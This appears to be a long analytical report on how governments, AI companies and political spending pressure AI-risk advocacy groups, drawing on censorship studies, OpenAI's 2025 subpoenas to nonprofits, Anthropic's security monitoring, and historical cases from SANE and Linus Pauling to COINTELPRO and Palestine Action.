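PauseAI UK's rule against illegal acts makes it unlikely to face such sentences. Registration rules are also less of a risk for a British group with foreign funding than for an American one. A UK scheme that began in July 2025 requires people to register political work directed by a foreign power, which means a state or its governing party. A grant from a private American foundation doesn't count, whereas under FARA a foreign foundation can be a foreign principal. Ministers have much stronger powers against groups they judge to be terrorist, and they used them against Palestine Action in 2025, but a lawful march gives them no grounds to do so.

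### What Chinese censors remove

China's authorities also pay close attention to crowds, but they step in much earlier, when people have only begun to write about one. The best evidence comes from *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (2013). Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts built a system that downloaded posts from 1,382 Chinese social media sites before censors could remove them, and later checked which had disappeared. Censors removed roughly 13% of the approximately 11 million posts collected, which covered 85 topics and dated from the first half of 2011.

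King and his colleagues looked for sudden bursts of discussion, found 87, and identified the event behind each. Censors removed far more posts when the event involved or might lead to collective action, such as a riot or a street protest. Posts that attacked the government were no more likely to be removed than posts that praised it. In one case censors deleted posts about a rumour that iodised salt protected people from radiation after the Fukushima nuclear accident. The rumour contained no criticism, but it had sent crowds to the shops.

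That study was observational, so the protest posts might have differed from the others in some unmeasured way. In *Reverse-engineering Censorship in China* (2014), the same researchers ran an experiment in which they opened accounts on 100 Chinese sites and submitted 1,200 posts. They randomly varied whether each post supported or criticised the government and whether it concerned an event with collective action. Posts about collective action were roughly 20 to 40 percentage points more likely to be censored, whichever side they took. Criticism alone made no clear difference. The researchers also set up their own social media site in China and learned from the software company's support staff how censorship worked.

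Both studies are old, and the Chinese authorities have tightened control over online speech since. The studies also measured only what happened to posts, not what else the authorities can do to a person or an organisation. Still, the results are consistent with Chinese scientists discussing AI's dangers in public, as the professor on Sanders's panel did. A Chinese PauseAI would be in much greater danger as soon as it named a date and a place for people to meet. Organisers of a march in London would have to give the police the same details, but the police would usually let the march go ahead.

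## How AI companies and other private opponents respond

A company can make criticism expensive without showing that the critic did anything wrong. Either side in an American lawsuit can use a subpoena to demand documents from people outside the case. In federal court, a lawyer can sign one without a judge's approval or any suspicion of wrongdoing. A recipient who objects in writing can usually withhold the documents until a judge rules, but by then has probably had to hire a lawyer.

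Responding to a company's demand for documents takes staff time as well as legal fees. Somebody has to search through years of emails and text messages, and in a small group that person probably also writes the briefings and answers reporters. If each of Encode's three full-time employees spent two weeks searching, the group would lose six weeks of work. Some of the messages may come from people who spoke in confidence, such as a legislator's aide or an employee of the company. Donors may fear that their names will come out, and insurers may refuse to cover the group because they think it is likely to end up in court. A group can suffer most of these harms even if the company never receives a document.

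### The OpenAI subpoenas of 2025

In 2025 OpenAI, which had started as a nonprofit, was trying to restructure as a for-profit company. Elon Musk, a co-founder who now ran a competitor, had sued over the change. In counterclaims that April, OpenAI (2025) accused Musk of continued attacks, including a "fake takeover bid". The company also suspected that Musk or another competitor was paying some of the small nonprofits that opposed the restructuring.

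Encode was one of them, and it had filed a brief in the lawsuit supporting some of Musk's arguments. *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports that in early August OpenAI served Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, with two subpoenas, one for Encode and one for him personally. A sheriff's deputy came to the door as Calvin and his wife were sitting down to dinner. At the time, California's legislators were still debating SB 53, a bill Encode had helped draft. It requires developers of the most powerful models to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state.

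Encode was not the only nonprofit to receive a subpoena. By October NBC News had counted at least seven that had, all of them critics of OpenAI, as Landymore later noted in *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics’ Houses With Threats and Demands*. The Verge gave the same number in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*. The recipients included the Future of Life Institute, the campaign group Ekō and the San Francisco Foundation, a long-established charity that makes grants in the Bay Area.

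Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, eventually published the list of documents that OpenAI had demanded from Encode. The blogger thezvi transcribed all nine requests in *OpenAI #15*, a post openly hostile to OpenAI's conduct. Six of them concerned Musk, bids to buy OpenAI, or contacts with Meta, its chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and the Future of Life Institute. In the other three, OpenAI went further and demanded the name of everyone who had ever funded Encode, with amounts and dates, all documents about OpenAI's own governance and structure, and all documents about SB 53 "or its potential impact on OpenAI", whether or not they concerned Musk.

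Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project was also served a subpoena at his door in Oklahoma, and his organisation received an identical one. OpenAI requested all of the group's funding sources and everything it had on OpenAI's governance, restructuring and investors, but did not ask Johnston about SB 53. In posts that thezvi reprinted, Johnston said this amounted to asking for the names of everyone the group had talked to about the restructuring, including reporters, congressional staff and ordinary citizens. He also wrote that Musk did not fund him, and that he would have told OpenAI so without a subpoena.

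Kwon described the subpoenas as routine. He said Encode had taken a side in a lawsuit without fully disclosing its funding, and OpenAI wanted to know whether it was working with anyone who had a commercial interest in harming the company. Lawyers normally ask for "all" documents and then negotiate, he said, so critics were reading too much into the word. He also said that OpenAI's outside law firm had used its standard delivery service, that deputies often do this work part-time, and that someone had phoned Calvin beforehand to arrange a time. The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* reported that Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, accused the groups of dodging the question of "who is really funding them".

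The groups denied any connection with Musk. Calvin said that Musk had never funded or spoken to Encode. Kwon had listed The Midas Project among organisations that were "suddenly newly formed" after Musk sued, and Johnston replied that it was 19 months old. It was therefore founded around March 2024, shortly after Musk's first lawsuit, so Kwon's order of events was roughly correct. But Johnston had also said publicly that Musk ran his AI company, xAI, so badly that it made OpenAI look "saintly in comparison", which makes it less likely that his group was a front for Musk. OpenAI suspected another recipient, the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity, partly because its chair lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC. The couple behind that company explained the name by saying that the street used to be called Tesla Street.

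OpenAI had some reason to ask about Musk. He was a very wealthy competitor with a grudge, and he had given $10 million to the Future of Life Institute in 2015. Anyone facing a lawsuit might reasonably want to know who paid for a brief supporting the other side. But the demands for everything about SB 53 and OpenAI's structure would have added little about Musk, because other requests already covered his involvement. The answers would have shown OpenAI how supporters of a bill to regulate it and opponents of its restructuring were planning their campaigns.

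Kwon said that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 and had only offered comments to bring it into line with other standards. *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025) reports that the company had written to Governor Newsom's office asking the state to treat developers as already compliant if they signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined the European Union's code of practice for AI. OpenAI had signed the European code, so it would have benefited from this exemption. It therefore had a direct interest in the negotiations when it asked for Encode's private messages about them, though this doesn't prove that the subpoenas were meant to help defeat the bill.

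### What the subpoenas led to

Calvin kept quiet about the SB 53 request until Newsom had signed the bill at the end of September. He told Goldman he hadn't wanted the story to become about Encode and OpenAI fighting. The San Francisco Standard had reported on the subpoenas that month, but the demands had seemed limited to Musk and Zuckerberg. On 10 October Calvin published the rest in a series of widely shared posts.

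Some of the criticism came from inside OpenAI. Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment, wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and acknowledged that he might be risking his career. He accepted that Musk was out to get the company, but The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports his warning that abuses of power come from many small, borderline choices that nobody challenges. Helen Toner, a former board member, praised some of OpenAI's safety work but condemned its "dishonesty & intimidation tactics" in policy. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher with little sympathy for safety campaigners, said the text Kwon published did not support Kwon's account of it.

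The dispute with Encode ended without a court ruling on whether OpenAI had been entitled to make its requests. Encode objected and handed over nothing, and Calvin said OpenAI never replied. Kwon said Encode's lawyers had denied having some of the material and refused to answer other requests, and that the period for gathering evidence had since closed. OpenAI could have asked a judge to enforce the subpoena if it thought the documents were essential to its case.

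*OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025) reports that at the end of August a federal magistrate ruled that OpenAI's further inquiries into Musk's $97.4 billion offer for the company, and into any part Meta or Zuckerberg had played in it, had to wait. The ruling was relevant to some of what OpenAI had asked Encode for, but the demand for documents about SB 53 raised a different problem. American courts give advocacy groups some protection against having to reveal their supporters and internal discussions, a doctrine developed partly to shield civil rights organisations from hostile state governments. In a post that calls its own analysis amateur, thezvi thought that several of the requests would have failed on this ground, though no judge had to rule on the question.

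OpenAI completed its restructuring that October. In January 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss Musk's lawsuit and sent it to a jury trial scheduled for late April, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026). If Musk's claims were strong enough to put before a jury, a safety organisation worried about OpenAI's structure could have supported some of them for its own reasons, although Kwon had found it suspicious that such an organisation would side with Musk.

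Weeks after the story broke, Johnston said that insurance brokers were refusing to cover The Midas Project because of news reports about its part in the lawsuit. Nonprofits buy insurance against legal claims, and people may be reluctant to serve on the board of one that can't get it. Johnston said that intimidation is one way to restrict an organisation's speech and "making them uninsurable is another". This is his account, and the insurers may have had other reasons. Brokers often ask applicants about legal demands, so the group might have been refused even if it had kept quiet about the subpoena.

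### Why OpenAI chose these groups

Little in this episode suggests that OpenAI was reacting to television or newspaper coverage. To explain the subpoenas, its executives and lawyers cited a court brief, campaigns against the restructuring and undisclosed funding. The nonprofits named as recipients included the San Francisco Foundation, which is not known for seeking publicity, but not PauseAI or Stop AI, which had protested outside the company's offices. The groups that received subpoenas had tried to influence decisions that mattered to OpenAI, especially whether the attorneys general of California and Delaware would let it restructure.

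Public criticism still played some part. The Midas Project publishes its findings about OpenAI and had organised an open letter on the restructuring, and OpenAI had to know about the group before it could suspect it. But the companies affected by a law or regulator will eventually notice a group trying to influence it, even if the group avoids publicity, because legislators consult those companies and hearings are public.

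A low profile may even make a demand for documents more harmful. PauseAI could give OpenAI a full list of its marches without embarrassing anyone, but an organisation that works through private briefings depends on aides and company employees who expect it to keep their names confidential. If they learned that OpenAI's lawyers had asked for all its correspondence, some might stop writing to the organisation, even if it refused to hand anything over.

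### What Anthropic watches

Companies can also gather information about activists without going to court. In The American Prospect, a progressive magazine, Boguslaw described how Anthropic does this, relying largely on the company's own words. In a 2025 podcast interview, Keon Ellison, who manages Anthropic's security operations centre, recalled an executive's trip to a major city the year before. Samdesk, a firm Anthropic pays to detect risks, noticed that organisers had moved a protest earlier. With about an hour's warning, security staff took the executive by another route to a hotel's service entrance.

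In the summer of 2026 Anthropic advertised for an intelligence specialist to investigate threats to the company. The advertisement listed "activism" as one of these threats, alongside terrorism, crime and foreign states that target the AI industry. The salary was between $180,000 and $230,000, more than PauseAI UK's annual running costs.

Anthropic also reports people to the police. In July it told The Wall Street Journal that it follows "concerning behavior over time through a person-of-interest process", and the newspaper found that the company had already been tracking several of the people it reported. The San Francisco Standard covered another case, in which a man told Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, that he had bought a semi-automatic rifle and had the chief executive, Dario Amodei, "in his sights". He later told a reporter that he had been joking. Anthropic alerted the police but would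 not show them the messages, citing internal policy.

The San Francisco Focal's *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026) counts at least nine police reports by Anthropic in 2026, five of them about conversations with Claude. It adds that the company gave police information identifying the users even when its own security staff doubted that the threats were credible. The Focal is a little-known local outlet, so its count needs confirmation.

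Boguslaw calls Anthropic's approach "pre-crime", a science fiction term for arresting people before they have done anything. In the podcast, a security manager at the company described the aim less dramatically, as moving from reacting to events towards "proactive and predictive and preventative" work. The article does not show Anthropic infiltrating a group or reporting anyone to the police for joining a lawful protest. The firebombing of Sam Altman's home and the incident in Anthropic's own lobby would also give any employer reason to want warning of further attacks.

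The advertisement still gives lawful activists reason to be uneasy, because it lists them with terrorists and doesn't explain what makes a protester a person of interest. Anthropic did not respond to Boguslaw's request for comment. Ulaş (2026) reported in *Yapay Zekâ Devinden Tartışma Yaratan Hamle*, an article on a Turkish culture site, that the company rejects the allegations. Anthropic could reasonably dispute that it is trying to predict crimes, but its own managers described the monitoring of protests.

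Exposure does make a difference in this case, but mainly when it comes from holding a demonstration. Organisers have to advertise a march to get people to come, and a security firm can read the advertisement too. A television interview doesn't bring a crowd to an executive's hotel, and an organisation that only held private meetings would give security guards very little to monitor. But the people Anthropic reported over their conversations with Claude had not sought publicity.

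### Money in elections

The industry's political spending puts pressure on the politicians AI risk groups are trying to persuade. Leading the Future, an industry-backed network of political committees, started with more than $100 million. That would have funded MIRI for about 14 years at MIRI's 2025 rate of spending. The network described its opponents as a "vast force" trying to slow the use of AI and create a patchwork of regulation.

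American political committees of this type can spend as much as they like on advertising, provided they don't coordinate it with a candidate. A legislator thinking of sponsoring an AI bill therefore has to consider whether it will bring hostile advertisements at the next election. If the legislator decides not to sponsor it, the committees get what they wanted without spending anything in that district. The group that wanted the bill loses a sponsor and may never learn why.

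The committees spend in response to policy influence. A group that avoided the press but found a sponsor for a strict AI law would face the same opposition as one that was on television every week. It might even be worse off, because fewer voters would have heard the case for the bill when a legislator came under attack for it. The committees have much less reason to spend against a street protest that isn't tied to legislation.

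### Strangers and foreign accounts

Individual campaigners have to worry about hostile strangers as well as companies. An interview gives potential harassers a campaigner's name and face. It is hard to judge how often people in AI risk groups are harassed, because the threats that reporters and police have described since 2025 were mostly against AI companies and their staff. Campaigners have fewer defences than companies, though, since a group of five people can't afford a security operations centre. Johnston told an interviewer that it was "a bit scary" to find that OpenAI had his home address. A process server has a lawful reason to visit, but harassers can find addresses too. A group can at least leave television interviews to one or two people who have considered and accepted the risk, and keep its newer volunteers off camera.

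Publicity also gives foreign governments material to use. An account run from abroad can repost a video of a march to stir up an argument among Americans, and the organisers may never know. OpenAI's June report described operations linked to China. The company is well placed to detect such operations because it can see how people misuse its models, but finding an operation doesn't establish how many people saw its posts.

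A repost by a foreign account does no harm in itself, but it can harm a group if a politician takes it as evidence that the two are connected. That risk grew in 2026 as Republicans in Congress asked for investigations into foreign influence on opponents of data centres. A private briefing gives a foreign account nothing to repost, but it offers little protection once a politician suspects the whole cause.

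### How organisations resist demands over AI

*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examines how organisations respond when people challenge their use of AI. The researchers gathered 87 possible cases from a database of AI incidents, earlier research and the news, and kept 43 in which identifiable people had made specific demands of an identifiable organisation. Three researchers coded how each dispute unfolded. The study found six kinds of resistance: organisations denied responsibility, denied or played down the harm, restricted people's ability to challenge them, defended the technology as the right choice, kept information secret, or made limited concessions and delayed the rest.

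The OpenAI subpoenas most closely match the study's category of restricting people's ability to challenge a company, but only loosely. One of the study's examples is Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, which argued that an Illinois privacy law didn't apply to it because it was based in New York, an argument a court rejected. Clearview was trying to keep its critics out of court altogether, whereas OpenAI made opposition more expensive and more public than the nonprofits had expected. OpenAI also demanded information from its critics, while in most of the study's secrecy cases the organisation hid information from its critics. In one case from Missouri, confidentiality agreements stopped elected representatives from telling residents about a planned data centre.

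OpenAI's letter about SB 53 looks like a limited concession, because it would have accepted the law in principle while exempting companies like OpenAI. The AI chief executives' September 2026 calls for a slower pace could turn out to be another, if their companies carry on as before. Pi and colleagues found that promised changes often arrive late or incomplete. Idaho agreed in 2017 to replace an algorithm that set disabled people's benefits, but had not fully done so by 2026.

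Anthropic's monitoring and Leading the Future's spending fit none of the six categories. Pi and colleagues studied visible replies to particular demands, while a security department or a political committee prepares for opponents who may not have demanded anything yet. So AI risk groups could read all 43 cases and still not expect either response.

The study also cannot establish whether publicity provokes resistance. Pi and colleagues relied on public sources, which they acknowledge favour high-profile disputes, so they had few quiet campaigns to compare with the publicised ones. They can say more about when publicity succeeds. In 2020 British students quickly forced the government to abandon an algorithm that had lowered their exam grades. Publicity added urgency to a decision that was already easy, because the harm was obvious, everyone knew who was responsible, and the government could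 use teachers' assessments instead.

The 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI training, also among the 43 cases, had plenty of publicity but none of those advantages. It warned of future harm, and a pause would have threatened the companies' main business. Pi and colleagues suggest that campaigners in this position may get further by first building up evidence and procedural safeguards, for example through coordinated requests for government records. SB 53 helps with this by requiring companies to disclose safety information that campaigners can use later. This may help explain why OpenAI's lawyers took more interest in a three-person nonprofit with a bill before the legislature than in the protesters outside the company's offices.

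## When pressure silences a group and when it backfires

OpenAI's subpoenas won Encode sympathy from people who had never backed it, but they may also have led to The Midas Project losing its insurance. Scholars of repression have predicted both kinds of outcome. Some predict that pressure deters people, who see what happened to someone else, decide the cause isn't worth the trouble, and leave. Another prediction is that pressure creates sympathy and attention, which bring in new supporters. Ritter, Sun and Tyson begin a study of backlash with the puzzle that governments repress to quell dissent, but sometimes more people join in as a result.

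Famous cases are a poor guide to whether pressure more often silences a group or backfires. Historians write about crackdowns that went wrong because they have little material on a group that closed after a year of letters from the tax authority.

### Injustice and an audience

Hess and Martin (2006), in *Repression, backfire, and the theory of transformative events*, argue that repression backfires only if people see it as unjust and news of it reaches concerned people in large enough numbers that the authorities can't ignore their anger. In 1991 a bystander filmed Los Angeles police beating Rodney King, a motorist, and television stations broadcast the tape. Officers had beaten other people far more severely, but few outsiders knew about those beatings.

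The same year, Indonesian soldiers fired on a funeral procession in Dili, in occupied East Timor. An independent investigation later counted 271 dead. The army had carried out worse massacres there without much reaction abroad, but this time foreign journalists were present, and a British filmmaker got his video out of the country. At least three governments suspended aid to Indonesia. The East Timorese resistance had recently shifted from guerrilla war to peaceful protest in the cities, which also made the shooting harder to excuse. In Kenya in the 1950s, by contrast, British forces killed tens of thousands of people with little outcry in Britain. The authorities hid much of the violence, and the Mau Mau rebels had used brutal methods themselves.

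Officials usually try to stop outrage from building. Hess and Martin list five methods: hiding the act, discrediting its target, describing the act as something more acceptable, getting an official body to approve it, and intimidating or bribing witnesses. They expect authorities in fairly open societies to rely less on secrecy and intimidation than on the other three. OpenAI's Jason Kwon used the third method when he called the subpoenas routine, whether or not he was right. A politician who calls an AI risk group a front for China discredits it in advance, which may make a later investigation look overdue.

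A group that people already know can resist pressure more easily. Reporters know how to reach it, and some of their readers have an opinion of it that didn't come from its accusers. In 1930 Lord Irwin, the British viceroy of India, hesitated to arrest Mohandas Gandhi, who was leading a march against the government's salt monopoly. Irwin wrote to his father that an arrest would offend many people who disagreed with Gandhi, because they thought of him as a religious leader. Gandhi's reputation delayed his arrest, but the British still arrested him a few weeks later.

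Not all exposure gives this protection. Someone who knows PauseAI only from reports about the firebombing of Sam Altman's home might welcome an investigation of the group. A small group is probably safer if a few reporters and legislators know from experience that it obeys the law than if a million viewers vaguely remember its name.

Hess and Martin chose their cases to develop a theory and did not test it on a larger sample, so their work can't show how often repression backfires or how well known a group must be before its reputation helps.

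### Why administrative pressure seldom causes outrage

Administrative pressure usually arrives in small steps over many months, and officials can describe each one as ordinary enforcement. A letter from the tax authority gives the press nothing to photograph, and the group's lawyer may advise it to say nothing in public. By the time a treasurer has resigned or a donor has withdrawn, a reporter would struggle to identify which event caused it.

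Police methods affected how well pressure worked against the civil rights movement in the American South. In Albany, Georgia, in 1961 and 1962, police chief Laurie Pritchett had his officers arrest marchers politely and spread them among jails in several counties. Martin Luther King left without winning any major concession. In Birmingham, Alabama, in 1963, police turned dogs and fire hoses on young marchers in front of photographers, and the pictures helped build support for the Civil Rights Act.

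Hess and Martin expect legal and administrative measures to backfire only where a sizeable movement already exists or can join in quickly. They give the example of John Richardson, a doctor who was treating cancer patients with laetrile, a substance from apricot kernels, when the authorities in California arrested him in 1972. The police had arrested other laetrile doctors in 1956 and 1967, and few people outside alternative medicine had noticed. But Richardson belonged to the right-wing John Birch Society, whose members formed a committee to defend him. By 1977 the committee had 30,000 members in 500 chapters, and by 1978 seventeen states had legalised or decriminalised laetrile.

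Richardson's supporters were wrong to believe that laetrile cures cancer, but they were numerous, organised and convinced that the state was taking away a patient's right to choose. Enthusiasm collapsed after researchers reported that laetrile had failed in a clinical trial. Hess and Martin conclude that factual claims are a potential weakness for any movement, because governments can afford expert inquiries and activists usually can't. AI risk groups make a major factual claim, that AI could cause human extinction. An official scientific panel that called this danger negligible could harm PauseAI more than an arrest would, even if the panel was mistaken.

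The American disarmament movement offers a closer precedent. W.E.B. Du Bois, the historian and civil rights leader, chaired the Peace Information Center in New York, which circulated the Stockholm Peace Appeal. The appeal demanded a ban on atomic weapons under "strict international control". An international communist committee had adopted it (Falzone 2012, *Communism and Anticommunism*), so suspicion of the centre had some basis. In 1950 the Justice Department told the centre to register as a foreign agent under FARA, and the centre dissolved within months. Prosecutors then charged Du Bois and several colleagues. A judge acquitted them in 1951, a year after the centre had closed.

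### Saudi prisoners and their followers

Saudi Arabia has imprisoned and tortured people for what they wrote online, so it is a severe test of whether fear silences critics. In *How Saudi Crackdowns Fail to Silence Online Dissent*, Pan and Siegel (2020) identified 49 well-known Saudis whom the government had imprisoned over their online activity between 2010 and 2017. Of these, 36 still had active Twitter accounts, and the government had released 25 of the 36 by the time the data were collected. Pan and Siegel compared these people's tweets before arrest and after release, and did the same for a sample of about 30,000 users who had replied to the prisoners or shared their posts. They also followed 14 similar figures who had stayed free. Arabic speakers rated samples of the tweets on a scale from −1, critical of the regime, to +1, supportive.

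Imprisonment deterred the people who were imprisoned. They tweeted less in the month after release and over the following year. Their tweets about the regime averaged about −0.7 before arrest and about +0.15 in the first month after release. The average became negative again over the year but stayed milder than before arrest. Posts about protests, which were already rare, almost disappeared. One liberal activist who had defended the Arab Spring revolutions praised Prince Mohammed bin Salman after release.

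The 14 similar figures kept tweeting as often and as critically as before. Google searches for the prisoners' names jumped after the arrests but soon returned to normal. The followers did not go quiet either, and on average they became more critical of the regime. Pan and Siegel call this a backlash, but the increase was not consistently statistically significant. The evidence that the arrests failed to frighten the followers is stronger than evidence that the arrests made them bolder.

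These Saudi followers had some reason to feel safe, because the government was jailing prominent people and there were far too many ordinary users to arrest. Pan and Siegel expect less backlash where the authorities make examples of ordinary people, or where the public can't see the repression. If police began questioning ordinary members of an AI risk group, its volunteers would have more to fear than most of the Saudi followers did.

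*The rebel alliance strikes back* (2017) found a different pattern among individual members of the Republic of New Africa, an American Black nationalist group. Repression made some of them more active, while others dropped out. According to Pan and Siegel, the members who withdrew had missed the protest where the authorities acted, and may have left because those who had been there thought them uncommitted. Shared danger seems to have united those who faced it and driven others away. PauseAI UK's regular volunteers, who know one another, are probably more like that group than like thousands of strangers on Twitter.

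The difference between how punishment affects its target and how it affects onlookers matters most for very small organisations. When Saudi Arabia silenced a popular cleric, millions of people could carry on the argument. If a group of five loses its only experienced spokesperson, it may close just as public sympathy for it is growing, though that sympathy may still help its cause.

### China's block on Instagram

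Censorship can also backfire without making anyone angry. On 29 September 2014, three days after protests began in Hong Kong, the Chinese government suddenly blocked Instagram in mainland China. People there could still reach it with a virtual private network (VPN), software that connects through a computer abroad. For a 2018 paper, the political scientists William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts collected 419,279 Instagram posts from September and October that users had tagged with locations in mainland China. The number of people posting in this sample fell from about 6,400 a day to about 3,400, so roughly half kept using Instagram despite the block.

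They needed a VPN to do so. VPN Express rose overnight from 1,229th to sixth among the most downloaded iPhone apps in China. A VPN also let them reach sites that the government had blocked for years. Mainland users created new Twitter accounts at about six times the usual rate, while Twitter use didn't jump similarly in Hong Kong, where the block didn't apply. Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the censors had blocked, including pages on the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown, suddenly got many more readers.

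Most of the new Twitter users had come for entertainment, and nearly 80% of the first accounts they followed belonged to artists, entertainers or athletes. But within two days they were mentioning Hong Kong politics about as often as established users. Three years later the dissident Liu Xiaobo died. Among the people who discussed his death on Twitter, about three times as many as expected had joined in the week after the block.

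Hobbs and Roberts argue that habit explains this better than outrage. People wanted their photographs back and came across political content by accident. Hobbs and Roberts expect the effect only when a block is sudden, the lost service is hard to replace and the authorities seldom punish people for evading the block. By contrast, the government slowed Google down for years before blocking it, which gave users time to find something else.

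An AI risk group can't expect much help from this effect, because if a government shut PauseAI's website, few people would miss it the way Chinese users missed Instagram. The Instagram case is more useful for showing a second reason why gradual pressure provokes less reaction than sudden pressure. Gradual pressure gives people time to adjust their habits, whether or not they think it is fair.

### SANE and Linus Pauling in 1960

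In 1960 the same Senate subcommittee pressured two opponents of nuclear testing, who responded in opposite ways. The first was the Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE), which the magazine editor Norman Cousins and other prominent Americans had founded in 1957. By the summer of 1958 it had about 130 chapters representing some 25,000 people, according to the encyclopedia entry *National Committee For a Sane Nuclear Policy*.

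SANE had booked Madison Square Garden in New York for a rally on 19 May 1960. Six days before the rally, the subcommittee questioned Henry Abrams, one of the organisers. It later published the hearing as *Communist Infiltration in the Nuclear Test Ban Movement*. Senator Thomas Dodd, who led the inquiry, accused communists of infiltrating SANE.

SANE's leaders gave in to the pressure because they wanted the political establishment to take them seriously. Abrams would not tell Cousins whether he was a communist, so Cousins removed him. That November SANE cancelled the charters of its New York groups, set up new committees in their place and barred communists from membership. Falzone reports that many of the New York groups resented having to apply for new charters. Many people left for more radical organisations, such as the Student Peace Union.

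The purge didn't satisfy the subcommittee. In March 1961 its chairman, James Eastland, repeated the accusation in a press release, citing secret testimony from 24 witnesses. Nine of them were leaders of local New York groups and had refused to answer questions about communist membership. SANE replied that it had dealt with those groups months earlier, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Back SANE Against Eastland*. The historian H. Stuart Hughes, a SANE sponsor, thought the subcommittee's real aim was to discredit the whole disarmament movement. If he was right, SANE could not have ended the attacks by changing its membership rules.

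An EBSCO reference article says Cousins's "confused response" to Dodd compromised SANE's early success. But Cousins kept his standing in Washington. In 1962 and 1963 he carried messages between President Kennedy and Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev in the months before their governments agreed to ban most nuclear tests. He might not have got that role if officials had believed he was protecting communists.

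Linus Pauling, who had won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry, would not cooperate in the same way. He and his wife, Ava Helen Pauling, had collected thousands of scientists' signatures on a petition to the United Nations for an agreement to stop nuclear tests. The subcommittee suspected that communists were behind the petition. On 21 June 1960 Dodd told Pauling to name the people who had gathered the signatures. Pauling refused because he believed they would suffer reprisals for helping him. He was willing to discuss his own part, and the signers' names were already known.

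Congress could have cited Linus Pauling for contempt, which carried up to a year in prison. He returned on 11 October, refused again, and heard no more about contempt. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Testimony of Dr. Linus Pauling, June 21 and October 11, 1960* was the subcommittee's report on the matter. Several newspapers had taken Pauling's side, and in 1963 he received the Nobel Peace Prize.

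His activism still hurt his career. He had given up the chairmanship of the chemistry division at the California Institute of Technology in 1958 under pressure from trustees, and he left the institute in 1963 after it reacted coolly to his peace prize. But these losses came from years of campaigning, and the refusal itself seems to have brought him mainly legal fees and several months of worry about prison.

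Pauling's refusal protected his volunteers, while much of the harm from SANE's compliance fell on its local volunteers. But the comparison doesn't prove that defiance works better, because Pauling was one of the most famous scientists in the world, held the letters himself, and had no board or chapters to consult. Abrams had also refused to answer questions, but he wasn't famous enough for his refusal to save him. A small group today would need a lawyer's advice before following Pauling's example, since defying a valid congressional subpoena is a crime.

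AI risk groups could face a choice about China similar to the one SANE faced. In June 2026, Senator Tom Cotton treated contact with Chinese scientists as evidence of foreign influence. If a senator does so again, a group could respond by cutting its ties with those scientists. Judging by SANE's experience, this might please some officials without ending the accusation, and members who valued those ties might leave.

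### COINTELPRO

SANE and Pauling knew who was accusing them, but the targets of COINTELPRO often did not. The FBI ran this secret programme from 1956 to 1971 to disrupt organisations it considered dangerous, including the Communist Party, civil rights groups, the Ku Klux Klan and the student left. Agents forged letters, sent anonymous accusations to employers and spouses, and encouraged tax audits. Senate investigators later found that the bureau had approved more than 2,000 such operations.

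The FBI's COINTELPRO could not backfire while it stayed secret, because an organisation can't rally its supporters against something it doesn't know about. Members who received a forged letter were more likely to blame one another than the FBI. Earlier media exposure was little help either, because friendly reporters had no evidence of the programme to report.

In March 1971 activists broke into a small FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and sent copies of its files to newspapers and members of Congress. One document recommended more interviews with dissidents, partly to convince them that there was "an FBI agent behind every mailbox". The bureau ended its covert programme against dissidents within weeks. A television reporter's lawsuit and a Senate inquiry revealed much of what was still secret about it, and in 1976 the attorney general restricted the FBI's domestic investigations.

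The outrage over COINTELPRO came too late for many of its targets. The FBI began a campaign against the student left in 1968, and Students for a Democratic Society broke apart the following year, although its members were also quarrelling for their own reasons. Secret pressure can still harm groups after it is exposed. Activists who know about COINTELPRO may see informers everywhere, and a small group that starts interrogating its own volunteers may do itself the damage the FBI intended.

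### The ban on Palestine Action

Britain's ban on Palestine Action was highly public. The group had spent years breaking into and damaging sites linked to the arms trade with Israel. In June 2025 its members entered an air force base and sprayed paint into the engines of two aircraft. Ministers banned the group under terrorism law in early July. Joining it or inviting support for it became a crime punishable by up to 14 years in prison, and displaying a sign in its support became a lesser offence.

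Opponents of the ban responded by holding up such signs in large numbers. Police arrested more than 500 people at one London protest that August and nearly 900 at another in September. Most of those arrested were not accused of damaging anything. By June 2026 prosecutors had more than 700 cases waiting, according to The Jewish Chronicle's *Over 700 cases against Palestine Action supporters set to go ahead* (2026).

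The courts have disagreed about the ban on Palestine Action. In February 2026 three High Court judges ruled it unlawful, though it stayed in force while the government appealed. On 15 June five Court of Appeal judges upheld it as a "justified and proportionate" interference with free expression, according to The Jewish Chronicle's *Palestine Action proscription is lawful, Court of Appeal rules* (2026). Shehadi's *Ban on 'violent' Palestine Action is lawful, UK Court of Appeal rules* (2026) reported that police made dozens of arrests outside that day. In the latest known step, on 30 July, The Jewish Chronicle's *Palestine Action founder allowed to appeal proscription in Supreme Court* (2026) reported that the group's co-founder, Huda Ammori, could appeal to the Supreme Court. Police had arrested more than 70 other people outside another London court.

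The ban backfired in Hess and Martin's sense. Many people thought it unjust to arrest someone for holding a piece of cardboard, cameras recorded the arrests, and a large movement over the war in Gaza already existed. The arrests also drew in people who cared about free speech and would never have damaged an aircraft. But the ban still made it a crime to run the organisation, and hundreds of its sympathisers faced prosecution. A government can tolerate a lot of outrage if it thinks it will win in court, and ministers had kept the ban in place for more than a year despite the protests.

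No British AI risk group has done anything similar, but the ruling would matter if a more radical group began damaging data centres. British law can treat serious damage to property for a political cause as terrorism. Green argues in *What the Palestine Action appeal decision tells us about terrorism law* that the law was already broad and that ministers' powers are now broad too. If ministers used those powers against such a group, someone who had only praised its aims in public might have to prove that this was not support for the group itself.

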